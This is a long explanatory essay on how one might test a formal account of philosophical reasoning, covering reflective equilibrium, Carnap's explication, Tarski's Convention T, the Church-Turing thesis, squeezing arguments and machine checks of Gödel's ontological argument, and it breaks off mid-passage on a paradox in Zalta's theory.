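# How to test a formal account of philosophical reasoning

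## What a formal account of philosophical reasoning is, and why it is hard to test

A formal account of philosophical reasoning is a set of rules, a mathematical model or a program meant to capture how people work out philosophical questions, or how they ought to. It should be explicit enough that someone with no feel for ethics or the theory of knowledge could follow it from a problem to a result without adding their own judgement, much as a person can do long division by following the steps.

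The ambition is old. In 1685, the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote of making reasoning so tangible that people in a dispute could say "Let us calculate" and see who was right. He hoped for a single method, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy* (2020) describes philosophers using different computational techniques for different questions, with no general method.

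### Formalizing an argument, a concept or the whole activity

Philosophers often formalize individual arguments, but they rarely formalize philosophical reasoning as a whole. A logician can put Anselm's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God into symbols, and a computer can then check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. People still have to judge for themselves whether the premises are true, whether the symbols preserve Anselm's meaning, and how much weight to give the monk Gaunilo's objection that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island.

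Formalizing a concept goes further, and probability is a good example. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about the nature of philosophy for many years, traces its history in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010). People once had no concept of probability. They then studied gambles and expected value, later treated probability as a degree of belief, and then found a rule for revising those degrees in light of new evidence. Each step produced a sharper formal tool. People took the next step by noticing that their concept was missing something and arguing about what should replace it, rather than by applying the tools they already had. A formal account of philosophical reasoning would have to cover this noticing and arguing.

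Dai later gave a rough sketch of what that involves in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) (metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people do it). Someone reasoning philosophically proposes new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, and evaluates existing ones. What they read and think also changes them, so they propose and evaluate differently next time. The computer that checked Anselm's argument does only a small part of the evaluating. The changes in the reasoner are hard to test because they happen inside people's heads and leave little written trace. Dai worries that an imitation of philosophers could look right from the outside and still reach different answers from theirs, with no good way to find this out beforehand.

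A program can also model reasoners without being an account of reasoning. In a simulation by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as an introductory example, each agent's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and each agent repeatedly moves to the average of the opinions close to its own. In typical runs, the population stays in many small clusters if "close" means within 0.01, splits into two camps at 0.15, and reaches agreement at 0.25. The model might help to explain why a philosophy department divides over some question, but it can't help determine which side is right, because its agents have no reasons for their opinions.

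### The comparison with mathematics and science

Much of the motivation for the project comes from mathematics and science, which already have something similar. A comment under the post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), almost certainly by Dai, argues that logic and set theory formalize mathematics and Solomonoff induction formalizes science. It describes both as "very far from perfect", but says that philosophy has nothing even remotely like them.

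The rules of logic and the axioms of set theory are enough to write nearly all of modern mathematics as strings of symbols. A simple program can check a proof in this form line by line, without any information about what the symbols mean. But most theorems have no written proof of this kind, and checking a proof doesn't give anyone a reason to believe the axioms. Kurt Gödel also showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this sort can prove every truth of arithmetic.

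Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts the next item in a sequence of data by averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses a computer could express, with more weight on the simpler ones. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof of the method's main limitation, using a version of Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a logic of induction. Putnam required that a universal method of prediction eventually detect every pattern a computer could generate, and that a computer be able to run the method.

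No method can meet both of Putnam's demands. If one did, a computer could run it to generate a string of 0s and 1s, at each step writing down a symbol to which the method gives a probability of one half or less. The resulting string would be computable, yet the method would never learn to predict it, because it would never give the next symbol a probability above one half. Solomonoff's average over all computable hypotheses meets the first demand but fails the second, so no computer can run it exactly.

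This result is damaging, but it's the kind that a tester of philosophical methods would want. Putnam could prove it because his target was exact. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, complains that philosophy lacks the formal definitions needed to judge whether an attempt at it has succeeded.

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai objects to using Solomonoff induction for philosophy as well, because a reasoner built this way could never discover that its own starting weights were wrong. It learns by shifting weight among hypotheses about the data, and those hypotheses don't include the possibility that this way of assigning weights is a mistake. People do ask whether it is a mistake, and Dai thinks it probably is, or at least that the scheme is incomplete. Even someone who doubts this can accept his point that the question is philosophical and the formal account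 of science can't address it.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson would dispute the contrast. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* presents his view that philosophy is a science, that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that it advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers. If that's right, the usual ways of testing a scientific model should carry over without much trouble. A commenter on the post asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well. The post leans towards Dai's view, without much confidence.

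The comparison with mathematics seems to be stronger evidence that philosophical reasoning lacks a complete formal account than that it always will. Mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before anyone had axioms for set theory, and someone surveying mathematics in 1700 could have said that it had nothing like a complete formal account either.

### Questions without an answer key

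A formal account of philosophical reasoning is hard to test because most of philosophy has no set of agreed correct answers. A pocket calculator is easy to test because its results can be compared with such a set. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls the answers to philosophical questions "generally unverifiable".

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, have a useful term for the questions that cause the trouble. A conceptual question, as they define it, has two properties:

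- Nobody has realistic access to the true answer, and there is no widely accepted method for resolving the question.
- People can nevertheless make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

Whether human beings have free will is a conceptual question. A question can be unanswered without being conceptual. For example, nobody may know yet whether a particular chemical compound can cause cancer, but scientists broadly agree on what sort of study would find out. A conceptual question must also be one that people can make progress on by arguing. No one will ever learn what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, but that isn't a conceptual question, because arguing about it gets nowhere.

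Many real problems are only partly conceptual. Cooper and colleagues mention voting, where what properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question, but whether a given list of properties contradicts itself is a mathematical one. Such problems are useful to a tester because parts of them can have checkable answers even when the whole does not.

Philosophy has few agreed answers partly because other subjects split off from it. According to *The Fundamental Problem of Philosophy*, it began as speculation about the world in general, and as people found reliable methods for some parts of it, those parts became physics, biology and so on. The problems without an agreed method remained in philosophy. Many of the solved problems that could serve as an answer key therefore now belong to other subjects. The problems that remain may also differ from the ones that left, so success on solved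 problems is a less reliable guide to success on open ones than it seems.

Timing also makes a formal account hard to test. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares philosophy to a computer that can go back and change its output. The computer has solved a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its final output is right, but an observer never knows whether another change is coming. If philosophy works this way, a good formal account could give a wrong answer when tested and correct it later, and a bad one could give a right answer that it later abandons.

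A commenter under Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suggested that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and that people may just be "making up random stuff" from their starting assumptions and surroundings. Dai replied that this was "definitely a possibility", and that he wished more people would study it. If the commenter is right, most of the tests could still be used to check whether an account matches the way people reason, or the way they would like to reason, but "correct" would mean only that it matches.

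### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have an informal description of how they reason, which an everyday case can illustrate. Suppose a woman believes that lying is always wrong, but also that she did nothing wrong when she lied to her grandmother about loving the jumper her grandmother gave her. These beliefs conflict, and she is surer about the jumper than about the principle, so she revises the principle: lying is wrong unless it spares someone's feelings and does no harm.

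Then she thinks of another case. Last month she told a colleague that his weak report was excellent, which seemed kind at the time. Because of her praise, he sent the report to a client, and he lost the contract. Her new principle implies that the lie was wrong. This time she keeps the principle and gives up her earlier judgement. If she continues to adjust either her judgements or her principles until they all fit together, she has reached what philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

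Nelson Goodman described this back-and-forth in the 1950s, but for rules of inference rather than morals. People amend a rule if it allows inferences they can't accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and used it to work out principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

Rawls started from considered judgements, the ones people make when nothing is likely to distort their moral sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Ideally, they should also consider every principle that might plausibly fit their judgements, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments, though Rawls doubted that anyone could do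 this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reflective equilibrium the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, which makes it a natural candidate for formalization. But the description in words leaves the hard decisions to the person using it. The woman gave up the principle in the first case and the judgement in the second. "She felt surer of what she kept" is a reasonable explanation, but it isn't yet a rule that anyone could program. When Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun built a computer model of the process, the RE model, in 2021, they had to replace such explanations with formulas.

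Reaching reflective equilibrium doesn't make a person right. Someone can meet all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement and still be confidently and badly mistaken, and if they adjust their other beliefs to fit the mistake, the result will be coherent. Two people who start from different judgements may also reach different equilibria.

### Four kinds of test

How, then, could anyone tell that a formal account was correct? A commenter put almost exactly this question to Dai under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, and suggested building better and better models of philosophy and checking them against each other and against human reasoning held back for the purpose. Dai thought this a risky thing to rely on. It would be easy to miss an error because nobody had known to test for it, and there could be whole classes of philosophical problems that no one has yet noticed. It's hard to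 see how any test could fully answer that worry, but there are four families of test that can catch other kinds of error:

- Internal consistency: an account that never contradicts itself, and that comes out well when someone uses it to decide which account to use, has met a condition that any correct account should meet, but a neat system of falsehoods could meet it too.
- Settled past problems: an account that starts from what people knew before a problem was resolved and arrives at the answer they later accepted has probably captured something about good reasoning, unless its designers, who knew the answer all along, built it in without noticing.
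- Expert judgement: if the account's results match the considered judgements of philosophers (in a looser sense than Rawls's: the judgements they still hold after checking them and hearing objections), it is probably responding to the things that trained people respond to, though philosophers disagree with one another and can also share a mistake.
- New puzzles: a correct forecast of where a fresh debate will end up is impressive because there was no answer to copy when the forecast was made, but the debate may have ended up in the wrong place, and predicting what philosophers will think is a different skill from reasoning well.

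## Stating what the account claims and what would count against it

A tester has to settle what a formal account claims before running any test, because the same result can refute one claim about the account without refuting another. Bacelar Valente illustrates this in *The faithfulness problem* with a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. Byrne gave people two premises: a woman has an essay to write, and if she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library. Of those who saw only these premises, 96% concluded that she will study late in the library. A second group also read that she will study late if she has some textbooks to read, and again 96% drew the conclusion. For a third group, the added premise was that she will study late if the library stays open, and only 38% drew the conclusion.

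In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion that already followed. So classical logic poorly described how the third group reasoned. This doesn't obviously count against it as a standard for how people ought to reason, because common mistakes in arithmetic don't count against arithmetic. One could also ask whether the other 62% would accept the logician's verdict once they had seen the rule behind it. Many probably wouldn't, and would say that the extra sentence had made them wonder whether the library was open.

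### Three things an account might claim

A formal account of philosophical reasoning may describe how philosophers reason, prescribe how people should reason, or offer a procedure whose results people would endorse. People would endorse a result, in this sense, if they would accept it after seeing how the procedure reached it and hearing the best objections.

| The claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
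|---|---|---|
| Philosophers reason this way | The account reproduces the conclusions, changes of mind and characteristic mistakes of philosophers whose work its designers didn't use | Philosophers regularly reach other conclusions, or reach the same ones by a different route |
| People should reason this way | The account does well on problems with an independent check, and avoids mistakes that people recognized only later | It recommends a plainly bad step, or a much simpler rule does better on the checkable problems |
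| People would endorse the results | Informed people accept the results on reflection, including some they disliked at first | They still reject the results on reflection, or their acceptance depends on who presents the case |

The first two claims differ most clearly over mistakes. If philosophers share a bias, a good description has to reproduce it, while a good prescription has to avoid it. A designer who hasn't chosen between the claims can therefore explain away nearly any bad result. The designer can say the account was only meant to improve on philosophers if its conclusions differ from theirs, or only meant to describe them if its recommendations look foolish.

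Some designers state what they claim for their model. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) require their RE model to be faithful to the core idea of reflective equilibrium and to help people answer questions about the method. Neither requirement implies that philosophers' minds work like the model or that its results are true.

### Carnap's four conditions

Whichever claim a designer makes, the account puts something exact in place of something vague, and philosophers have thought for a long time about how to judge such replacements. Rudolf Carnap called the process explication. It has two steps, as Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, explains. Someone first clarifies informally which meaning of a word is at issue, for instance by listing cases where the word clearly applies and cases where it clearly doesn't. They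 then give explicit rules for using the new concept. Carnap judged the result by four conditions:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter.
- Exactness: the rules for the new concept are more precise than the old usage.
- Fruitfulness: people can state many general laws with the new concept.
- Simplicity: the rules and the laws are simple. Carnap used this condition to choose between concepts that do well enough on the other three.

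Carnap's standard example is the everyday concept of a fish, which biologists replaced with a concept he called piscis, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. Whales aren't piscis, although people once took them for clear cases of fish. So a good replacement can classify clear cases differently from the original concept.

This is awkward for a tester, because the designer of a formal account can defend any disagreement with philosophers by comparing it to the biologists' decision to stop counting whales as fish. But the biologists could justify that decision, since they could say far more that was true of all piscis than of all the things people called fish. If a formal account overrules a judgement that nearly everyone shares, it seems fair to ask the designer what the account explains or settles in return.

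Carnap's conditions are better for comparing accounts than for deciding whether one passes or fails. Each is a matter of degree, and Brun stresses that an inexact concept has no single correct replacement, only several that are more or less adequate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap didn't present his list as complete or as a set of necessary or sufficient conditions.

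### Tarski's test for a definition of truth

The logician Alfred Tarski had a pass-or-fail test for definitions of truth. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) begins with an example. Any adequate definition must imply that the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white, and it must imply the matching statement for every other sentence of the language. This requirement is the core of what logicians call Convention T. *Tarski's Convention T*, by Corcoran and Weber, examines a second clause, which requires in effect that only sentences count as true.

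Any two definitions that pass the test count exactly the same things as true. Both make "snow is white" true exactly when snow is white, so they agree about that sentence, and the same argument works for every other sentence. They also agree about everything that isn't a sentence, since neither counts such things as true.

Tarski also required formal correctness, which he kept separate from this test. A definition of truth can't rely on the word "true", and the language has to have an exactly specified structure. Everyday English doesn't qualify, partly because it contains sentences like "This sentence is not true", which lead to a contradiction whether we count them as true or false.

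Tarski's Convention T sets out what a definition of truth must imply about each sentence. For example, it must imply that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and a tester can check this without knowing whether snow is white. A similar test would be useful for accounts of philosophical reasoning, but a philosophical argument doesn't come with a statement of how good it is, so a tester can only write down partial requirements. One might be that an account must let a person give up a principle when they find that it conflicts with a judgement they are much surer of. A list of such requirements could rule out bad accounts, but many different accounts would pass it.

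Tarski thought that his definition of truth matched common usage fairly well, and that questionnaires could check this. He didn't claim that it was the right conception, because he thought people use "true" for several concepts, and he was willing to use another word for his own. In one group he had heard about, only 15% agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, but 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if, and only if, it is snowing. Philosophers who are asked whether an account matches their reasoning could similarly reject a general description that fits, so it's safer to ask them about particular cases.

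### The faithfulness problem

Even a precise test needs someone to decide whether the formal version represents the original. Bacelar Valente calls this the faithfulness problem. His main example is the first proposition in Euclid's *Elements*, which shows how to construct an equilateral triangle on a line AB. Euclid draws a circle centered on A that passes through B, and another centered on B that passes through A. He then draws lines from A and B to C, a point where the circles cross. AC equals AB because both are radii of the first circle, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the second, so all three sides are equal.

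In 2009 Jeremy Avigad, Edward Dean and John Mumma published a logical system, E, that was meant to follow Euclid's proofs line by line. They invited readers to check this by comparing the two versions. Bacelar Valente did so and found a difference. Euclid draws the line AC, sees it as a radius, and applies the definition of a circle. E has a rule that goes straight from "C is on the circle" to the equality of the lengths, without drawing the line or mentioning radii. Bacelar Valente sketches a closer version, but admits he can't prove that his own is faithful either.

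The difference probably matters if E is meant to describe how Euclid thought. It hardly seems to matter if E is only meant to show that Euclid's conclusion follows, although Bacelar Valente points out that the claim that this gap is harmless is itself an informal argument that nobody has formalized. Kant will be harder to formalize than Euclid, whose proof is short and written in some of the most regimented prose of the ancient world.

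Byrne's library experiment raises the same problem. Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen challenged Byrne's conclusion that people don't reason by logical rules. They argued that people take the first premise to mean "she will study late if she has an essay to write and nothing gets in the way." The sentence about opening hours mentions a possible obstacle, so people who don't conclude that she will study late are reasoning logically from the premise as they understood it. The 38% counts against a logical account only if the first premise is encoded without the condition that nothing gets in the way. Stenning and van Lambalgen's encoding may well be the better one, but a tester who can choose encodings after seeing the results can make almost any account fit them.

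### How the Church-Turing thesis won acceptance

No formal method settles whether a formalization is faithful, but people have sometimes come to agree that one is. The best example is the Church-Turing thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets out the evidence for it in detail.

The informal notion is that of an effective method, which is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, in a finite number of steps, without insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. In 1936 Alonzo Church proposed that the functions people can calculate in this way are exactly those that his formal system, the lambda calculus, can define. Alan Turing independently proposed that they are the ones an imaginary machine can compute by reading and writing symbols on a tape. Church presented his proposal as a definition,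 but the logician Emil Post objected that it was a working hypothesis, and that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

One kind of support was that different definitions agreed. Turing's definition looked very different from Church's, but he quickly proved that the two picked out the same functions. Later attempts, including Post's own systems and the register machines of the 1960s, did too. The logician Georg Kreisel wasn't impressed, and asked "what excludes the case of a systematic error?", since equivalent definitions are all wrong if one of them is.

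People also looked for counterexamples, but a Turing machine could compute every function they knew how to calculate. This is good evidence, though a counterexample can still turn up later, as one did for an earlier proposal. In the 1920s it was possible to hope that a simpler class, the primitive recursive functions, included every calculable function. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside that class that people could calculate by rote.

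Turing's analysis of a human computer did the most to persuade people. ("Computer" was then the name of a job.) He listed what he took to be the essential features of someone calculating by rote:

- They write on paper that can be divided into squares, with one symbol in each.
- They can tell apart only finitely many symbols and take in only a limited number of squares at once.
- What they do next depends only on the symbols they are looking at and their state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter.
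- Their work breaks down into simple steps, each of which changes at most one symbol.

Turing then showed that a Turing machine can do anything that a person with these features can do. Kurt Gödel had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", but he described Turing's analysis as correct "beyond any doubt". He later complained, though, that Turing had ignored how the mind keeps developing as it is used, so the number of its states might grow without limit.

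Philosophers still dispute whether the Church-Turing thesis can be proved. Saul Kripke argued that a computation is a kind of deduction, that first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") can express any mathematical deduction, and that the thesis then follows from known theorems. But his second step, known as Hilbert's thesis, connects an informal notion to a formal one, just as the Church-Turing thesis does. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) treats it as an unprovable assumption from which the Church-Turing thesis follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proofs from axioms have the same limitation, because they convince only people who already agree that the axioms capture effective calculation. Turing thought that the arguments for his thesis were ultimately appeals to intuition.

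### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Kreisel found a way to rely very little on intuition. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, reconstructs Kreisel's example, which concerns the informal notion of validity for first-order arguments only. An argument is valid in this sense if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, however one reinterprets its non-logical words.

1. Find a precise condition that is clearly enough for validity. Kreisel's was that the argument has a proof in a standard system of rules. Each rule leads only from truths to truths, so a chain of them does too.
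2. Find a precise condition that every valid argument clearly meets. Kreisel's was that the argument has no counterexample in the natural numbers. If someone can reinterpret an argument so that it is about numbers, with true premises and a false conclusion, it can't be valid.
3. Prove that whatever meets the second condition also meets the first. Here this is a theorem, which follows from the usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem.

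S is the set of arguments that meet the first condition, I is the set of informally valid arguments, and N is the set of arguments that meet the second condition. The steps give S ⊆ I ⊆ N ⊆ S, where ⊆ means "is contained in". Because the chain starts and ends with S, all three sets are the same. The informal notion therefore has a sharp boundary, even though nobody defined one.

*From foundations to applications* (2026) classes the first two premises as philosophical or conceptual and only the third as mathematical. It also argues that anyone who accepts all three has to accept that there are sets no computer could generate, which is a surprisingly large commitment for an argument about what "valid" means.

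Smith adds that Kreisel's squeezing argument doesn't start from ordinary intuitions. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "The cup contains some water, so it contains some H2O molecules" is valid, and logicians had to sharpen the notion of validity informally before Kreisel could apply his argument to it. They could have sharpened it in other ways. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* goes further, arguing that such arguments fail to capture any single informal notion of validity.

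The hard part is usually the second step, finding a necessary condition. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, tries to squeeze the notion of a calculable function. The first step is easy because everyone agrees that a person could in principle follow a Turing machine's program by hand. But Turing's own list of features is too strict to be a necessary condition, because it in effect gives the workspace a fixed shape, and people insert extra sheets of paper and throw others away. Smith needs a condition loose enough that every calculation meets it and tight enough that he can prove the third step.

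### Which of these supports philosophy could have

Agreement between independent formalizations is the most promising evidence. It would be striking if people with different ideas of what philosophy is built different accounts that kept reaching the same results. Agreement among five versions of reflective equilibrium would be much less striking, because they could easily share the kind of systematic error Kreisel described.

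A search for counterexamples is also possible, but its results would be less clear. Ackermann could show that his function was calculable by giving the steps. If someone presents what they consider good philosophical reasoning that an account can't reproduce, other philosophers may disagree that it is good.

Turing's kind of analysis looks much harder to repeat for philosophy. He could list the features of a human computer because the job excluded insight and ingenuity, and philosophy depends on both. Gödel's complaint also applies more strongly here. It barely weakened an analysis of people calculating by rote, but an account of philosophical reasoning has to cover the changes in the reasoner that Dai described.

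A full squeeze seems out of reach for now. Validly deriving a conclusion from premises one has good reason to accept might be sufficient for reasoning well, at least when the conclusion isn't absurd. A possible necessary condition is never knowingly accepting a contradiction, but the philosopher Graham Priest has defended the view that some contradictions are true. Even if both conditions held, most philosophical reasoning would meet the necessary one but not the sufficient one. A tester could still count it against an account if it rejected reasoning that met the sufficient condition or accepted reasoning that violated the necessary one.

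*Prawitz's semantics and Walton's argument schemes* is closer to philosophical practice. It applies Kreisel's approach to patterns of argument that support a conclusion only presumptively, as when someone believes a claim because an expert made it. It treats the approach as a back-and-forth in which intuitions are used to correct the formalism and the formalism is used to refine the intuitions, which is more realistic to hope for than a theorem.

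### The circularity objection

A more basic objection is that choosing a standard for good philosophical reasoning itself takes philosophical reasoning, so a tester has to trust some way of doing philosophy before testing any.

This is a version of the problem of the criterion, which comes from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* presents it as two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? It seems that nobody can answer either without first answering the other. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm saw three responses. A particularist assumes that some propositions are true and works out a criterion from them. A methodist assumes a criterion and uses it to decide which propositions are true. A sceptic says that we can't answer either question. Chisholm thought that all three beg the question,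 but he preferred particularism because it at least lets people make progress.

The tests in the previous section include both of the approaches he distinguishes. A tester who checks an account against settled problems is a particularist about those problems, and one who requires consistency is a methodist. Using both kinds of test doesn't break the circle, but it makes the tester less dependent on either assumption, because a bad account would pass only if the settled answers and the general standard both failed to expose it.

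Another reply is that the demand is too strong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* notes that if a source of beliefs can give us knowledge only after we know that it is reliable, we face the problem of the criterion again and risk radical scepticism. Nobody could trust their memory or eyesight on those terms. But without the demand, knowledge seems too easy to get, because a person could rely on a source to show that the same source is reliable. A middle course is to seek reflective equilibrium between the particular answers and the standards, but this is a poor way to test an account of reflective equilibrium, because the account would be judged by its own method.

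The most helpful reply in practice is to use tests that rival views of philosophy all accept. In *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, Brun argues that two people can debate what democracy is without talking past each other, even if they don't share a definition, as long as they share a starting point, such as agreeing that Sweden is a democracy and North Korea isn't.

People who disagree about what philosophy is could still agree on some tests for an account of philosophical reasoning. Someone who thinks philosophy is a science and someone who thinks it is the analysis of concepts can agree that an account has failed if its verdict on an argument changes when the premises are reordered. They can also agree that Gaunilo's perfect island was a relevant objection to Anselm, whatever they think of Anselm's argument. Such tests will be fairly weak, because rivals agree on the easy things, and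 several very different accounts may pass them all. They are still useful for rejecting accounts, because a designer can't dismiss a failure as the tester's philosophical prejudice.

### If there is no correct method

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* doubted that there is a right way to do philosophy, and contrasted it with computation, where people did find something deep and universal. The commenter compared good philosophy to good optimization algorithms, some of which work better than others on the problems people care about, though none is best for every problem.

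On this view, the prescriptive claim has to change from "people should reason this way" to "this way of reasoning works better for these purposes", and the tester has to name the purposes. The descriptive claim stays the same, and the claim about endorsement becomes the most important of the three. Another commenter suggested working out which approaches we endorse for questions that have no right answers, and noted that this assumes some agreement about who "we" are. A tester would have to say whose endorsement counts, and might find that two groups endorse different accounts.

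The comparison with computation also suggests testing the view itself by seeing whether independent attempts to formalize philosophical reasoning converge, as the definitions of computability did. Repeated convergence would make it harder to believe that there is nothing to find, while continued disagreement among careful attempts would increasingly favour the sceptical commenter. There are too few attempts so far to tell.

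### What to write down before testing

A tester can do most of this on one page, written before anyone runs the account. Suppose the account takes a person's judgements about lying and returns general principles.

1. **The claim.** State it in a sentence that could turn out false. "The account captures moral reasoning" is too vague. "Adults who give the account their judgements about lying will accept its principles after hearing objections" can fail, and it is plainly a claim about endorsement.
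2. **The encoding rules.** Say how an informal judgement becomes an input, and who makes the translation. It helps if two people encode the same material separately, without knowing which result the designers hope for, and the tester reports how often they differ.
3. **The free settings.** List everything that the designers can adjust, and fix the values or the range to be tried. The RE model of Beisbart and colleagues, for example, has three weights, which have to add up to one but are otherwise open. Tuning such weights to the test cases invites overfitting.
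4. **The baselines.** Name the simple rivals that the account has to beat. One could be to leave all the person's judgements as they are and offer no principles. Another could be to offer everyone the same principle, such as "lying is wrong unless it prevents serious harm".
5. **The failing results.** Say what would count as failure, with numbers where possible. The account might fail if people accept its principles no more often than they accept the one-size-fits-all principle. The tester should also say in advance what would justify blaming the encoding instead of the account, because after a bad result the designers will be tempted to blame the encoding.

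## Checking the account for contradictions and applying it to itself

It makes sense to start with two checks that need neither an answer key nor a panel of experts. A tester can look for contradictions in the account and apply the account to the question of which account to use. Philosophers have tried both checks on theories they cared about, and the results were sometimes embarrassing.

### Finding contradictions by machine

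In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If an account implies both that Anselm's argument is good and that it isn't, a few valid steps lead to the conclusion that every argument is good.

A contradiction counts against an account only if it is in the account's own rules. An account can describe a person with conflicting beliefs without contradicting itself. An account of reflective equilibrium has to describe such people, since the woman who lied about the jumper began with a principle and a judgement that conflicted.

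Once the rules are written in a formal language, two kinds of program can help check them for contradictions. A theorem prover searches for proofs, so a tester can have it try to prove a contradiction from the rules. A model finder searches for an imaginary situation, usually a very small one, in which all the rules hold. If it finds one, the rules are consistent. If neither program finds anything, the tester has learned little.

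Theorem provers also reveal unnecessary premises. Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta gave a prover their own three-premise reconstruction of Anselm's argument and discovered that the conclusion followed from just one of the premises. This makes it much easier to ask whether that premise assumes what Anselm wanted to prove.

### The contradiction in Gödel's ontological argument

Kurt Gödel wrote his own version of the ontological argument in 1970. He started from the idea of a positive property, defined a Godlike being as one that has all positive properties, and tried to prove that such a being necessarily exists. The logician Dana Scott made a small change when he copied out Gödel's notes.

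Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo encoded both versions for the theorem prover Leo-II. Leo-II has no built-in notion of necessity, so they treated each statement as a function that gives "true" or "false" for each possible world. "Necessarily p" is then true at a world if p is true at every world that counts as possible from there. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) report in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* that Leo-II found an inconsistency in Gödel's own version, which philosophers had missed.

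The fault lies in Gödel's definition of an essence. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Gödel counted a property as an essence of a thing if it entails all of the thing's properties. One property entails another if, necessarily, whatever has the first also has the second.
2. Nothing can have the property of not being identical to itself. It is therefore trivially true that whatever has this property also has any other property, so it entails every property and counts as an essence of everything.
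3. A thing has necessary existence, in Gödel's sense, if for each of its essences there must be something that has it. Gödel's axioms make necessary existence a positive property, and they imply that any positive property could belong to something.
4. So there could be a thing with necessary existence. If there were, something could have the property of not being identical to itself, and nothing can.

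Scott added the requirement that a thing actually have its essence, which blocks the second step and restores consistency. Kirchner and colleagues note that Leo-II reached the strange property in step 2 by blind guessing. A human reader would probably not have tried it, because it is useless for almost anything else.

Benzmüller and Scott later worked through Gödel's manuscript as literally as they could and removed the inconsistency in two ways, one of them new. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) then moved the whole collection to Lean, a different proof checker. A comparison tool confirmed that all 548 statements were unchanged, and Lean accepted new proofs of every named result. The findings are therefore very unlikely to come from a bug in one program.

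### When a consistent theory is still a bad one

Scott's version is consistent, but its premises imply that whatever is true is necessarily true. Jordan Howard Sobel had already noticed this by hand, and the provers confirmed it. For example, if you had toast this morning, you couldn't have had anything else. Philosophers call this modal collapse, because the difference between what is true and what has to be true disappears.

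A consistency check doesn't detect modal collapse, because a world in which everything is necessary contains no contradiction. A tester should therefore list some things that an acceptable account must not imply, and have the prover try to derive each of them as well as a contradiction. For an account of philosophical reasoning, the list could include "all arguments are equally strong" and "nobody should ever change their mind".

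The repairs to Gödel's argument had problems of their own. According to Gödel, a property is positive exactly when its negation isn't. C. Anthony Anderson kept only half of this, that the negation of a positive property isn't positive, and adjusted two definitions so that the argument still worked. Melvin Fitting instead counted a property as positive only if it belongs to the same individuals in every possible world. Computer checks confirmed that both versions avoid the collapse and still reach Gödel's conclusion. But Anderson's version allows more than one Godlike being, and if honesty is positive in Fitting's sense, no honest person could have been dishonest. A theorem prover can't determine which of these consequences is acceptable.

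### A paradox in Zalta's theory of abstract objects

Gödel's argument fits on a page or two. Zalta's *Principia Logico-Metaphysica* is a whole formal system for metaphysics, so it's closer to the size a formal account of philosophical reasoning would be.

Zalta distinguishes two ways of having a property, encoding it and exemplifying it. Sherlock Holmes encodes the property of being a detective, because the stories attribute it to him, but he doesn't exemplify it, because no such detective exists. Ordinary objects only exemplify properties, while abstract objects like Holmes can do both. In Zalta's theory, for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties meeting that condition.

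Romane Clark and George Boolos each saw that a careless theory of abstract objects that encode properties leads to a contradiction. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one doesn't exemplify. An abstract object that encodes only K would exemplify K if and only if it didn't exemplify K.

- Suppose it exemplifies K. Then it encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify. The only property it encodes is K, so it doesn't exemplify K.
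- Suppose it doesn't exemplify K. Then it encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify, namely K, so it does exemplify K.

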